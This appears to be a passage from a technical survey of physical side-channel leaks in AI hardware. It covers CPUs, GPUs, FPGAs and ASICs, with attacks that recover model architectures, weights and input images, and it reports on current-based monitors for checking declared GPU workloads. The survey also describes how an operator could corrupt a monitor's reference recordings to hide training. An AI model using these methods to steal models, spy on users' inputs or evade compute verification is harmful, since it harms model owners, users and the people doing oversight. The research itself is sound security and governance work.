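*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used RAPL to infer the architectures of image classifiers on a Xeon processor. The observer rented space on the same machine as the model and ran a program in a separate container, which isolates a program and its files from others on the machine. The observer could query the model and could read the energy counters a thousand times a second, but could not look inside the model's container.

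A classifier learned to recognise layers from 50,000 traces of 10,000 architectures. It then needed only one trace per model to identify the layers of 1,152 architectures it had not seen, some of them 152 layers deep. Its layer sequences were 99.75% accurate, measured by how many layers would have to be added, removed or replaced to correct them, and almost all needed no correction. For details such as the size and number of a layer's filters (its small grids of weights), it scored 99.60% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications.

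The workload helped such a slow meter reach this surprising precision. Each query contained 64 to 256 pictures, which the model processed as a batch, so most layers lasted for many readings. In one trace, a single convolutional layer took up more than half of the readings and a fully connected layer only one or two. Gao and colleagues assigned 99.4% of the readings from convolutional layers to the right layer type, but only 92.9% of those from average-pooling layers, which do much less arithmetic. If a service handled one picture at a time, each layer would finish sooner and give an observer fewer readings.

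Gao and colleagues assumed no prior knowledge of the target model, but they did assume it resembled the models they had trained on. Those were variants of a few well-known families and random combinations of similar layers. The number of filters was always a power of two, and the test included neither the grouped convolutions common in lightweight models nor the transformer designs that language models use. The method recovered no weights, although they describe recovering the architecture as a step towards stealing them.

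The observer also needed training traces from the same processor model. When Gao and colleagues applied their classifier to a different Intel chip, its accuracy in recovering the layer sequence fell to 59.83%. Retraining it with traces of 100 architectures from the new chip raised accuracy to 97.55%, so a different processor hinders the attack only until the classifier is retrained. Running a web server on the same machine reduced accuracy only slightly, from 98.13% to 94.77%. A program designed to keep the processor and memory as busy as possible reduced it to 46.71%, but few operators would be willing to run one permanently.

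### Who can read the meters

Whether software can access energy readings depends on the processor, the operating system and the owner's settings. The table shows access on Linux as Lipp and colleagues described it in 2020. Later drivers may have changed what software can read.

| Processor | Energy or power readings | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Whole processor, all cores together, and memory | Administrators only, after the 2020 update |
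| AMD, from the Zen generation | Whole processor and each core separately | Administrators only |
| Arm | Different for each chip and board | Ordinary users on some systems, including NVIDIA's Jetson TX2 and Ampere's Altra |

AMD's power readings may reveal more than Intel's because they cover each core separately. Lipp and colleagues could distinguish instructions on Ryzen and EPYC processors, and on one Ryzen chip the readings also varied with the Hamming weight of the data. An observer would have needed administrator rights, so the danger is mainly to systems that try to protect programs from the machine's own administrator.

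Arm designs processors but other companies build the chips, so there is no single equivalent of RAPL to restrict. The Jetson TX2, a module for edge devices, let any program read the power of its CPU and GPU separately. Most Android phones also use Arm processors. Sanjaya and Mishra cite an attack in which an ordinary Android app read energy measurements to infer what was in the training data of an AI agent on the phone. The attacker first had to insert specially made samples into that data.

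Restrictions on Intel machines have had gaps too. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that programs inside containers could still read RAPL in version 20.10.18 of Docker, a widely used container system. They told Docker's security team, which acknowledged the problem and planned to release a fix that September. Of the 12 types of Amazon virtual machine they listed, six also gave customers access to the counters. They recorded a model's energy use on one of these six and found a pattern similar to the one on their own machine, but they did not spy on another customer's model. To do that, an observer would first have to get a virtual machine on the same physical computer as the target.

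### Leaks that need no energy meter

Blocking access to RAPL's energy readings does not hide power use completely, because a processor near its power limit changes its clock speed. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with CPU frequency readings, which ordinary Linux users could still see. They recovered the sequence of layers with 99.04% accuracy, nearly the same as with RAPL. The frequency traces looked quite different from the energy traces, but each type of layer still left a recognisable pattern.

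Matrix units inside CPUs add another source of leakage. *FeatureBleed* found that Intel's AMX leaks information through timing, but it did not measure power, so it does not show how much an observer could learn from AMX's power draw. AMX multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, which should make individual values harder to find in a power trace.

Power management can cause delays that leak information. A processor may switch off an idle accelerator to save energy, and the next program to use it then has to wait while it starts up again. Sanjaya and Mishra cite an attack called GateBleed that inferred whether a record was in a model's training data by timing such delays, without measuring power.

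## How do GPUs leak?

Arithmetic that would take a microcontroller millions of steps runs on a GPU in large simultaneous batches, so a single multiplication is very hard to find in the power draw. Whole layers are easy to find, because thousands of threads start a layer together and all of them must finish before the next layer starts. In line with this, researchers have worked out the complete architectures of networks running on desktop GPUs from several metres away. Nearly all the weights they have recovered came from small edge modules with a probe beside the chip, and only from a network's first layer or two.

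### How a GPU runs a layer

To run a layer, a program launches a function on the GPU with hundreds or thousands of threads, each calculating part of the layer's output. The GPU divides the threads among its streaming multiprocessors, which each have their own arithmetic units and registers. NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a module for edge devices, has one multiprocessor, and the newer Jetson Orin Nano has eight. Each multiprocessor splits its threads into groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally carry out the same instruction together. On both modules, four warps in each multiprocessor can start an instruction in the same clock cycle.

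CUDA cores are the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Tensor Cores only multiply matrices, but do it much faster. A single Tensor Core instruction on the Orin Nano can multiply a 16 × 16 block of inputs by a 16 × 8 block of weights, which takes 2,048 multiplications. Each of the 32 threads in a warp supplies some of the numbers and receives some of the results.

Developers rarely write this code themselves. NVIDIA's TensorRT software, for example, takes a trained network, times several ready-made routines for each layer and keeps the fastest. The source code is not public, and the choice of routine depends on the layer's size and the GPU. An observer looking for weights needs to know the order in which the chip adds the products, so a leakage model that fits one layer may not fit the next.

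Other features of GPUs also hide single values. Many registers change at once, so each adds little to the total power draw. The GPU does not always run its warps in the same order or at the same moment, and its clock speed drifts, so a given multiplication appears at different times in different traces. Some instructions add several products together before writing to a register, which mixes the effects of several weights.

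More threads make the attack harder, but by less than their number suggests. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) increased the batch size on the Orin Nano from 1 to 16, which raised the number of threads in one layer from 512 to 7,232. The number of traces needed to find a weight rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The module can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra work made the layer take longer to run instead of making it more parallel.

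### Architectures

A GPU is almost idle for a moment between operations, and its power draw falls sharply. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used these drops to recover network architectures. They measured the magnetic field around a desktop GPU's power cable, which follows the current the GPU draws. Their attacker needed access to the cable and the size of the network's input, but did not need to run software on the machine or see the network's outputs.

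On a Titan V, the method matched 96.8% of the samples in the traces to the right operation. Convolutions made up three-quarters of those samples and were among the easiest to recognise, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Average pooling and the sigmoid activation function, which run for much less time, scored only 0.50 and 0.59.

Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, correcting the results would have meant adding, removing or changing an average of about 12 operations per 100. Since 40 networks needed no corrections, the other 24 must have averaged about 31 per 100.

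A thief who recovers a model's architecture still has to collect data and train the copy. Maia and colleagues trained their copy of ResNet-101, a well-known image classifier, on the same data as the original. It performed about as well, classifying 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original.

They also reported that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, but not on the numbers involved. In the A100 experiment of Bhalachandra and colleagues, the data did change the GPU's power, by as much as 67%, but that experiment compared random matrices with matrices whose entries were all the same. Ordinary pictures probably differ from one another much less than those matrices do, so their effect on power could easily be too small to detect next to the difference between two layers.

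The method worked best when the observer could practise on the same model of GPU as the target. It correctly identified 94.5% of samples even when the practice and target GTX 1080 cards were in different computers. It performed poorly on an older GPU when all the practice data came from newer ones. Edge modules also leak architectures. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU* presented an attack on 15 popular image-recognition designs, using EM emissions from a Jetson Nano.

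Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, showed that the observer does not have to be near the cable. Parts of a GPU, such as the memory clock and the voltage regulators, give off radio waves all the time. As the GPU reads and writes its memory, the strength of these waves changes, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as

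received signal(t) = carrier(t) × activity(t)

where the carrier is the steady emission and the activity is mainly memory traffic. Each layer has to fetch its weights and inputs and store its results, so the traffic follows the sequence of layers and reflects their sizes.

One attack used a GPU's emissions to identify the number and types of layers in a model with 97.6% accuracy, and details such as filter sizes with 94.0%. It worked through walls and at distances of up to 6 m. The observer did not have to know the size of the input or send the model any queries, though knowing the type of GPU helped. The experiments covered 141,000 inference runs on five high-end consumer GPUs. In a data centre, the emissions of many GPUs running different jobs would overlap, so these results may not apply there. The attack was not designed to recover weights.

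### Weights from edge GPUs

Before *BarraCUDA* (Horvath et al., 2025), physical attacks on GPUs had recovered only the architectures of neural networks. *BarraCUDA* used electromagnetic measurements to extract weights from EfficientNetB0, a compact image-recognition network with millions of parameters. The network ran on two edge modules using code from TensorRT.

On the Jetson Nano, which has no Tensor Cores, the attack recovered 9,564 parameters, all 16-bit floating-point numbers, from the first two convolutional layers. The hardest ones took up to 20 million traces. On the Orin Nano, it recovered 316 parameters, all 8-bit integers, from the first layer only, using up to 3 million traces. The software ran this layer on the CUDA cores even though the module has Tensor Cores. The attack also recovered 8-bit weights from a separate test network with a single fully connected layer.

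The observer in these experiments had the device, could open it, and had an identical one to practise on. The observer also knew the network's architecture and inputs, and usually had to choose the inputs to recover 8-bit weights. Horvath and colleagues used random weights instead of trained ones. They also added biases to the first layer, which normally has none, to show that they could recover biases too.

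The attack got further with 16-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, even though a 16-bit weight has far more possible values, about 35,000 in the range from −5 to 5 that the attack searched. The instruction for 16-bit numbers keeps its two products in separate halves of a register, so an observer can guess one weight at a time. The instruction for 8-bit integers multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to one running total, so in most layers an observer has to guess four weights together, which gives 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The first layer was an exception because its images had only one colour channel, which left most of the four places empty.

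The attack was slow. Horvath and colleagues spent 10 days collecting traces from the Jetson Nano and another day or two aligning them. Each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes to calculate. At that rate, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work. The researchers concluded that extracting the full model was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. They did not test that, and they recovered less than 1% of the network's parameters. Summaries can make the result sound broader, as when Mohammadi and colleagues credit the attack with reconstructing parameters "with high accuracy", which is true only of the layers it targeted.

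NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage.

### Tensor Cores and language models

Larger networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, which *BarraCUDA* did not attack. Some of the same researchers attacked them in *Kraken*, published in March 2026. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network on the Orin Nano, again from EM emissions measured close to the chip. The weights were 8-bit integers. The observer knew the architecture and chose the inputs so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. Otherwise, each result would have combined four weights, as it did on the CUDA cores.

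Parallelism can help the observer when the parallel units share a weight, and this sharing matters more than the number of units. In this layer, a warp multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the changes in 16 running totals all depend on that weight. An observer who models all 16 gets a stronger signal than one who models a single total and has to treat the other 15 as noise. The FPGA units that Brosch and colleagues studied instead multiplied one input by many different weights, so neighbouring units obscured each weight.

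Horvath and colleagues give the average number of traces needed per weight as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. The average for 8-bit weights in *BarraCUDA* was also about 300,000, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Combining several results that depended on the same weight reduced the number needed further, to about 10,000 in one example.

The long-range part of *Kraken* ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a much larger GPU, the RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a complete pass through the model. These passes were clearly visible in the traces, so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches also took visibly longer.

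The evidence for weights was much weaker. Horvath and colleagues measured from 100 cm away, through glass, and looked for one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. They assumed that the observer already knew the seven weights before each target, which left 5,106 possible values for it. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in only one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. A correct value would reach the top twelve by chance only about once in 425 attempts, so the signal almost certainly depended on the weights.

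The attack on the small network relied on choosing its inputs, which does not work on a language model. The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first matrix multiplication, so an attacker who chooses the words still cannot choose the numbers being multiplied. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the long-range leakage is not yet practical, and that extracting every layer of a model remains difficult even with close-range measurements.

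### Data-centre GPUs

The most detailed evidence of leakage from data-centre GPUs concerns model architectures and comes from the GPUs' power telemetry. Chaudhuri and colleagues first saw a pattern on a laptop GPU running small translation models they had built. These were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with an encoder that reads the whole sentence and a decoder that produces the translation word by word. As the text grew, each new word took more work, and the power rose in steps. A convolutional network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 W or so, with no sign of its separate layers.

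They then recorded the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, for two minutes at a time while each model ran repeatedly. Their best accuracies were 95% for language-model families and 91% for vision models, and the averages over five rounds of testing were 89% and 85%. Each group had eight models from four families. Four of the eight language models were from the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time.

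Once Chaudhuri and colleagues knew the family, they could identify the exact model every time. This was easier than it sounds because one family had only two members, with 12 and 24 layers, and T5 had four. The test traces also came from the same models as the training traces. The method can therefore recognise a model that the observer has already profiled, but they did not show that it can work out the design of an unfamiliar one.

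Cloud providers can divide one GPU among several customers with a feature called Multi-Instance GPU, which gives each customer separate computing units and memory. The power sensor still covers the whole GPU, so each customer's reading includes the power that the others use. When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran another job beside the target model, they still identified the model's family 89% of the time on average. Operators can prevent this by turning off telemetry, as NVIDIA advises for partitioned GPUs and confidential computing.

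None of these studies recovered a weight from a data-centre GPU, whether from telemetry or with a probe. Telemetry is a particularly poor source because each reading, as with RAPL, mixes the effects of an enormous number of weights. A probe would take readings much faster. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected that their attack could be extended to data-centre GPUs with more effort, because these chips have many more multiprocessors to measure, but they did not try it.

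### Checking what a GPU is running

Inspectors could identify a GPU's workload from the same power patterns that spies use. An international agreement restricting AI training would need a way to check that operators were not secretly training models on their GPUs, without relying on telemetry that the operators could falsify.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used an external probe to measure the supply current of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, as it ran 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of current measurements, even for models it had not seen. Training stands out because the current dips during the optimiser update, when the GPU changes the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, leaving the arithmetic units less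 busy. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kHz, tens of thousands of times slower than the GPU's clock. An inspector can therefore identify the type of work from measurements too coarse to reveal individual weights.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and it can fail on permitted work absent from its training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two classifiers released with the earlier study on new recordings from an H200. One labelled all of an ordinary language model's prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one entire run of hidden training.

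Kimpson's alternative was to learn only what permitted work looks like. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the inspector makes reference recordings of that work. Software then scores each five-second window of current by how unusual it is compared with those recordings. The threshold is the score that 95% of windows in a second set of reference recordings stay below. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the software raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

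Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings, in which the declared activities were reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. It also detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The check caught training under all of the several disguises Kimpson tested, but none had been tuned to defeat this detector.

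The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the GPU was generating text, but with so little data, the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. If the overall rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for 10,000 GPUs, each with its own monitor, inspectors would have more than 1,000 false alarms to investigate every hour.

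An alarm means only that the current does not look like the declared work, and the operator may not be training a model. Undeclared scientific computing, for example, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. An inspector would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of a violation.

The check depends entirely on its reference recordings. If they leave out some of the declared work, the failure is usually obvious to an inspector. When Kimpson used only recordings of token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle.

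A bad reference can also make the check fail silently. Kimpson kept the software trained only on token generation but added idle recordings to the data used to set the threshold. The software scored the idle windows as unusual, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, but it appeared to work perfectly because it raised no alarms on declared work.

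A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training a model while the inspector makes the reference recordings. Because the threshold depends on the top 5% of scores, training only has to make up about 5% of the recordings used to set it. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. A reference from a single session flagged 29% of token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own session.

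Inspectors can also test the monitor by running some training themselves. This would have exposed the problem in the case with the idle recordings, where the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. Ordinary training is not always enough to reveal a fault, though. When the threshold recordings included a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a run that mixed training with inference. The test therefore has to resemble the hidden work the inspector is worried about.

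All of Kimpson's AI workloads used one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one GPU. Large models train on thousands of GPUs at once, and a commercial operator might run many models under constantly changing demand. The reference would have to include every type of work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works as the number of types grows.

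## How do FPGAs leak, and what changes when tenants share one?

A GPU uses the same circuit for every model, but an engineer configures an FPGA's circuit for a particular model or a family of similar models. The engineer decides how many multiplications happen at once, how many bits each number has, where data is stored between steps and the order in which it moves. As Etim and colleagues point out, the same network can be implemented as many different circuits, each with its own pattern of switching. Knowing that an FPGA runs VGG-19, a standard image classifier, is therefore not enough to predict its power trace.

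Researchers have recovered input images, weights and architectures from FPGAs, but most of their methods depend on a particular kind of circuit and would need reworking for another.

### How the layout shapes the trace

Many FPGA designs stream data through the neural network. FINN, an open-source tool from the chip maker Xilinx (now part of AMD), gives each layer its own hardware and passes the results straight to the next layer. Several layers are active at once, so their power draw overlaps in the trace. The DPU (deep learning processing unit), a commercial Xilinx design, works more like a processor. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes the DPU's instruction scheduler, which controls shared memory and compute engines. Layers that take turns on the same engines should be easier to separate in a trace than layers that run side by side.

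Small chips rarely have room for a separate unit for every neuron, so designers make each unit handle several neurons in turn, which is called folding. With fourfold folding, 16 units process a layer of 64 neurons in four turns. Meyers (2026) examined how folding affects leakage in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. On one small FPGA, a design with 16 units per layer used 74.5% of the chip's logic, and one with four used 52.5%.

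Folding obscures a layer's size. A 64-neuron layer folded four times and an unfolded 16-neuron layer both keep 16 units busy at any moment, so they may draw similar power. Meyers tested the effect on small networks with three hidden layers (the layers before the output layer), each containing 16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons. A classifier trained only on unfolded layers always identified the size of other unfolded layers, but identified only 44% of folded layers correctly on a second FPGA. Training it on folded layers as well raised this to 79%. In the example Meyers gives, with fourfold folding, accuracy reached 100% when the observer worked out the folding first.

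Meyers presents this as an improvement from 44% to 100%, but the classifier that scored 44% had never seen a folded layer, so 79% is a fairer baseline. The observer also had only four possible sizes to choose from and knew when each layer started and finished.

Meyers identified the folding correctly at least 98% of the time on the second FPGA at room temperature. Accuracy never fell below 93% when that chip ran at 0 to 70°C, even though all the training traces came from a chip at room temperature.

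### Recovering input pictures

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, demonstrated the first power attack on a neural-network accelerator. They attacked an FPGA running a four-layer network with binary weights that classified handwritten digits in 28 × 28-pixel images. The FPGA kept the most recent rows of the image in a line buffer, a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, to avoid fetching the same pixels repeatedly as the first layer's grid of weights slid across them.

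This arrangement is efficient, but it leaks the outline of the picture. While the grid moves over a plain background, the numbers in the arithmetic unit hardly change, so few bits flip and the power draw is low. The power draw rises when the grid reaches part of a digit. In a simulation, the arithmetic unit used more than 80% of the line buffer's power, so the other components did little to obscure this difference.

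Wei and colleagues tested how recognisable the recovered outlines were by giving them to another network, which correctly recognised 99.2% of the original digits. It recognised 81.6% of the outlines when the attacked network's first layer used a 3 × 3 grid, and 64.6% with a 5 × 5 grid. A larger grid touches the digit sooner and leaves it later, which thickens the strokes in the recovered picture and could make a 1, for example, look like an 8.

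An observer who could first run known pictures through the same accelerator did better. After doing this with 300 pictures, Wei and colleagues could estimate the brightness of individual pixels in 200 others. The second network then correctly classified up to 89% of the recovered digits with the smaller grid and, according to Méndez Real and Salvador, 79% with the larger one.

In both cases, the observer knew the network's structure and the size of the pictures but not the weights, and needed detailed power measurements. Wei and colleagues thought an insider at a hosting company or someone on the accelerator's design team could obtain these measurements. The method for recovering outlines relies on a plain background. Ultrasound scans and X-rays often have one, but the experiments covered only digits. Etim and colleagues likewise found that pictures with strong contrast were the easiest to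 attack.

*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) used electromagnetic emissions from an FPGA board to infer the class labels of a classifier's inputs and outputs, but not to reconstruct the pictures. The method needed no detailed knowledge of the hardware or software because a neural network learned the relevant patterns from example traces.

### Recovering weights

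The FPGA studies that recovered weights directly mostly used small circuits and gave the observer a lot of information. Méndez Real and Salvador describe an attack by Dubey and colleagues on a network with binary weights and three fully connected layers, each with 1,024 neurons. The network took 28 × 28-pixel digits as input. The observer could choose the inputs and knew the architecture and how the hardware worked, so only the weights were secret.

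This accelerator added its products in an adder tree, a circuit that adds numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting totals in pairs, and so on for ten stages. A first-stage total depends on two binary weights, which have four combinations. A second-stage total depends on four weights, which have 16 combinations, and the final sum depends on all 784 weights for a neuron in the first layer. The early totals therefore reveal far more about individual weights than the final sum does.

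Sources differ on how many traces the attack needed. Méndez Real and Salvador report that it needed 45,000 measurements to identify the correct weights with 99.99% confidence. Karazuba, writing for the chip company Rambus, quotes the researchers as saying attacks on the unprotected design could succeed with only 200 traces. The two figures probably refer to different tests or different standards of success.

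Yoshida and colleagues needed 100,000 power traces to recover the nine 8-bit weights in a 3 × 3 systolic array. The observer knew the network's architecture and the accelerator's design, and the FPGA contained only the array, not a complete accelerator. In an earlier electromagnetic study of a three-layer network, the same group recovered 19 of the 20 targeted 8-bit weights.

These are tiny fractions of a useful model. The researchers could also check their answers against the true weights, which a thief would not have. In the similar arrays that Li and colleagues tested, adding columns hid most of the weights from an observer without a practice device. We therefore can't reliably estimate how many traces a large accelerator would require from the number needed for nine weights.

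An attacker can also copy a model without reading its weights from a trace. Yu and colleagues used EM measurements to infer the architectures of binary networks with up to 23 layers. They narrowed the search by allowing only a few filter sizes and assuming that the hidden layers were identical. They then trained substitutes on the original networks' outputs for carefully chosen inputs. The best substitutes were between 1.1% and 26.2% less accurate than the originals.

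### A commercial accelerator with encrypted design files

In the weight-recovery attacks by Dubey and Yoshida, the observer knew how the accelerator worked, but buyers of commercial designs often lack that knowledge. Xilinx, for instance, publishes the DPU's design files on GitHub but encrypts them under IEEE 1735, an industry standard for protecting circuit designs.

*Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether physical side channels can reveal a model running on the DPU. Encrypting the design files stops people from reading them, but it does not change how the configured circuit behaves or what it leaks.

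Horváth and colleagues report that the attack recovered the hardware architecture, the number and types of the model's layers, the sizes of its grids of weights, and 8-bit weights. The observer knew the inputs but not the model's architecture or the accelerator's internal design. The search assumed common settings, such as each grid moving one or two pixels at a time.

According to the summary of their conference talk, Gongye and colleagues recovered all of the model's parameters. Their target was much closer to a real product than the nine-multiplier arrays in earlier work. A standard accelerator is an attractive target because many customers use the same design, and knowing how data move through it may help an attacker with any model that runs on it. The attacker must still recover each model's weights separately.

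### Why tenants can observe each other

A large FPGA can hold several independent circuits, so a cloud provider could save money by renting parts of one chip to different customers, called tenants. The provider can place each tenant's circuit in a separate region and block every data connection between regions, but the regions still draw current through the same network of supply wires.

These wires have some electrical resistance, so the voltage falls when the current through them rises:

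change in voltage ≈ −resistance × change in current

A burst of activity in one tenant's circuit slightly lowers the voltage available to its neighbours. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so signals in the neighbouring circuits take longer to arrive. A tenant can configure ordinary logic as a sensor that measures this delay, such as a time-to-digital converter, which outputs the delay as a number. The tenant can then estimate changes in voltage without physical access to the chip or access to anyone else's data.

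Such a sensor responds to activity across the whole chip, but most strongly to nearby circuits. In 2021, Moini and colleagues used on-chip sensors to recover 28 × 28-pixel images of digits from the first layer of a binary network. Méndez Real and Salvador report that the sensor had to be right next to the target circuit and that the observer knew both the architecture and the weights. Single readings were so noisy that the target also had to process the same picture many times, up to 6,000 in some tests, and few real users would send the same picture thousands of times.

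On one FPGA board, the recovered pictures had a correlation of up to 0.745 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a board with a larger FPGA, the best result was 0.678. Moini and colleagues also ran a similar experiment on F1, Amazon's first cloud FPGA service, and showed that cloud hardware can leak in this way. Amazon gave each F1 chip to one customer at a time, so the researchers had to supply both the sensor and the target, and did not spy on another customer.

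### Recent results on realistic accelerators

Meyers's thesis includes an attack, first published with Huegle and colleagues in 2023, that reconstructs each input picture from a single trace of voltage readings. The researchers used FINN to convert LeNet, a small image classifier, into an FPGA design. They trained a generative network to produce pictures from the readings of one board, then attacked another board of the same type after recompiling the design to move its parts to different places on the chip.

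Like Wei and colleagues, the researchers measured success by how often a classifier recognised the recovered pictures. Both sets of pictures had ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They trained the generative network in two ways, and the table shows the main results, using the better of the two for each test.

| FPGA under attack | Pictures | Conditions | Accuracy on recovered pictures | Accuracy on originals |
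|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Digits | Different board from practice, 25°C | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Small | Digits | Different board, 70°C | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Small | Digits | Different board, model retrained with new weights | 92.9% | 98.9% |
| Small | Clothing | Different board, 25°C | 65.0% | 88.0% |
| Larger | Digits | Different board | 55.1% | 98.9% |
| Larger | Digits | Same board as practice | 73.0% | 98.9% |

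The attack still worked well when the temperature or weights changed, so an observer could practise on a public architecture without the target's exact model. It did much worse on images of clothing, where a shirt and a pullover may differ only in small details, and on the larger FPGA, which had about six times as many logic cells. Meyers suggests that the sensor readings varied less on the larger chip. Moini and colleagues' results also got worse on a larger chip, so tests on small boards may overstate the danger to cloud services, which use large FPGAs.

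Recognition rates can also overstate how much a trace reveals, because a generative network trained on thousands of digits learns what digits look like and can draw a clean 7 from limited information. The recovered digits were recognisable more often than those of Wei and colleagues, but their pixel values were further from the originals, which suggests that the network was filling in some detail. That would matter to an observer trying to identify a person's handwriting, but not to one who only wanted to know which digit was in the picture.

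The thesis later extended the attack to speech. The target networks recognised spoken words from a set of 35, and the observer reconstructed either the sound wave or a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies present at each moment. One second of the audio contained 8,000 samples, about ten times the number of pixels in a digit picture. Recovering single words from a known set is still much easier than transcribing a conversation.

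Anyone who controls a model's training can make the model leak more. A classifier's final answer normally has little effect on power draw, so it is hard to read from a power trace. Meyers trained networks whose power draw depended more strongly on the answer, which improved output recovery by up to 33% without any change to the hardware. A model from an untrusted supplier could therefore contain a leak that inspecting the FPGA design would not reveal.

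### Do cloud providers let customers share an FPGA?

As of October 2026, cloud providers did not let customers share an FPGA, according to Etim and colleagues. Amazon's F2 service, generally available since December 2024, allows only one customer per FPGA, like the older F1. Researchers have built systems that let tenants share a chip, and Etim and colleagues say that providers are exploring the idea. For now, the published attacks between tenants show what could go wrong if providers offered such a service.

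Giving each customer a whole chip does not rule out a hidden sensor. Customers often build their circuits from other companies' components, and one of these could contain a power monitor, a possibility Wei and colleagues considered in 2018. Encrypting a component's design files may not prevent this, since *Evil from Within* reports that an attacker can recover the encrypted DPU design, alter it and encrypt it again. The sensor would still need some way to send its readings out.

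### Using the same leakage for safety

The owner of an accelerator can use voltage sensors to check that it is working properly. Networks often give confident but wrong answers when they receive data unlike anything in their training set, such as pictures from a damaged camera. Conventional checks usually examine the network's outputs after it has finished. Meyers recorded the voltage patterns that normal inputs produced and flagged inputs whose patterns differed. This check runs alongside the network and can raise a warning before the answer is ready.

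Hardware faults can also change the voltage pattern. If a bit in memory flips, for example, a weight may take the wrong value and affect many calculations. Error-correcting codes can repair such errors in memory but do not protect the arithmetic circuits. Running three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote protects both, but needs about three times as much hardware. Meyers trained a classifier to detect faults in binary networks from the voltage readings, without changing the accelerator. In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, a one-page summary of the research, Meyers reports that the classifier detected faults in less than a second and added almost nothing to the hardware. Meyers also reports that the check for unfamiliar inputs outperformed leading methods for networks with low-precision numbers.

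A model's owner can also use voltage patterns to check whether a remote FPGA is running their model. The owner sends specially designed inputs and compares the resulting pattern with the expected one. In Meyers's tests, this method identified the correct model every time across different architectures, boards and temperatures. The owner needs access to the sensor readings but not to the model's outputs.

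These uses complicate efforts to remove the leakage. Meyers also trained networks to leak less, which made reconstructing inputs about 66% less successful, but a network with a flatter voltage pattern may also be harder to monitor. A cloud provider that banned every voltage-sensing circuit would prevent customers from using such circuits to check their own accelerators.

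## How do ASICs and in-memory computing chips leak?

An ASIC's owner cannot respond to a leak by loading a different circuit, as an FPGA's owner can, because the factory has fixed the chip's multipliers, registers and wiring, the route data take between units, and the number formats those units accept. The owner can choose only the model and, within the compiler's limits, how it runs.

The maker can therefore add protection that a customer cannot. Before manufacture, it can simulate the circuit's power draw, find the parts whose draw depends most on the data, and add balanced logic or masked circuits. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes the restrictions a customer faces on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for phones and other devices. Its compiler accepts only 8-bit weights and a fixed list of operations, and the chip cannot run "if" statements. These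 restrictions rule out most published defences, such as skipping some multiplications at random or splitting each number into random shares in hardware.

### A systolic array, step by step

In a weight-stationary systolic array, each unit holds one weight while inputs move across and partial sums move down. Suppose one column has two units, with the weights 2 and 3. The first pair of inputs is 4 and 1, and the next pair is 1 and 5.

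| Clock cycle | Upper unit (weight 2) | Lower unit (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Idle |
| 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 + 3 × 1 = 11 |
| 3 | Idle | 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 |

The upper unit passes each product down to the lower unit, which adds its own product and sends the sum out of the column. The second input of each pair enters one cycle after the first, so it reaches the lower unit at the same time as the matching partial sum. Each input also moves to the next column, where it is multiplied by a different weight one cycle later. A new pair can enter on every cycle, which keeps nearly all the units busy.

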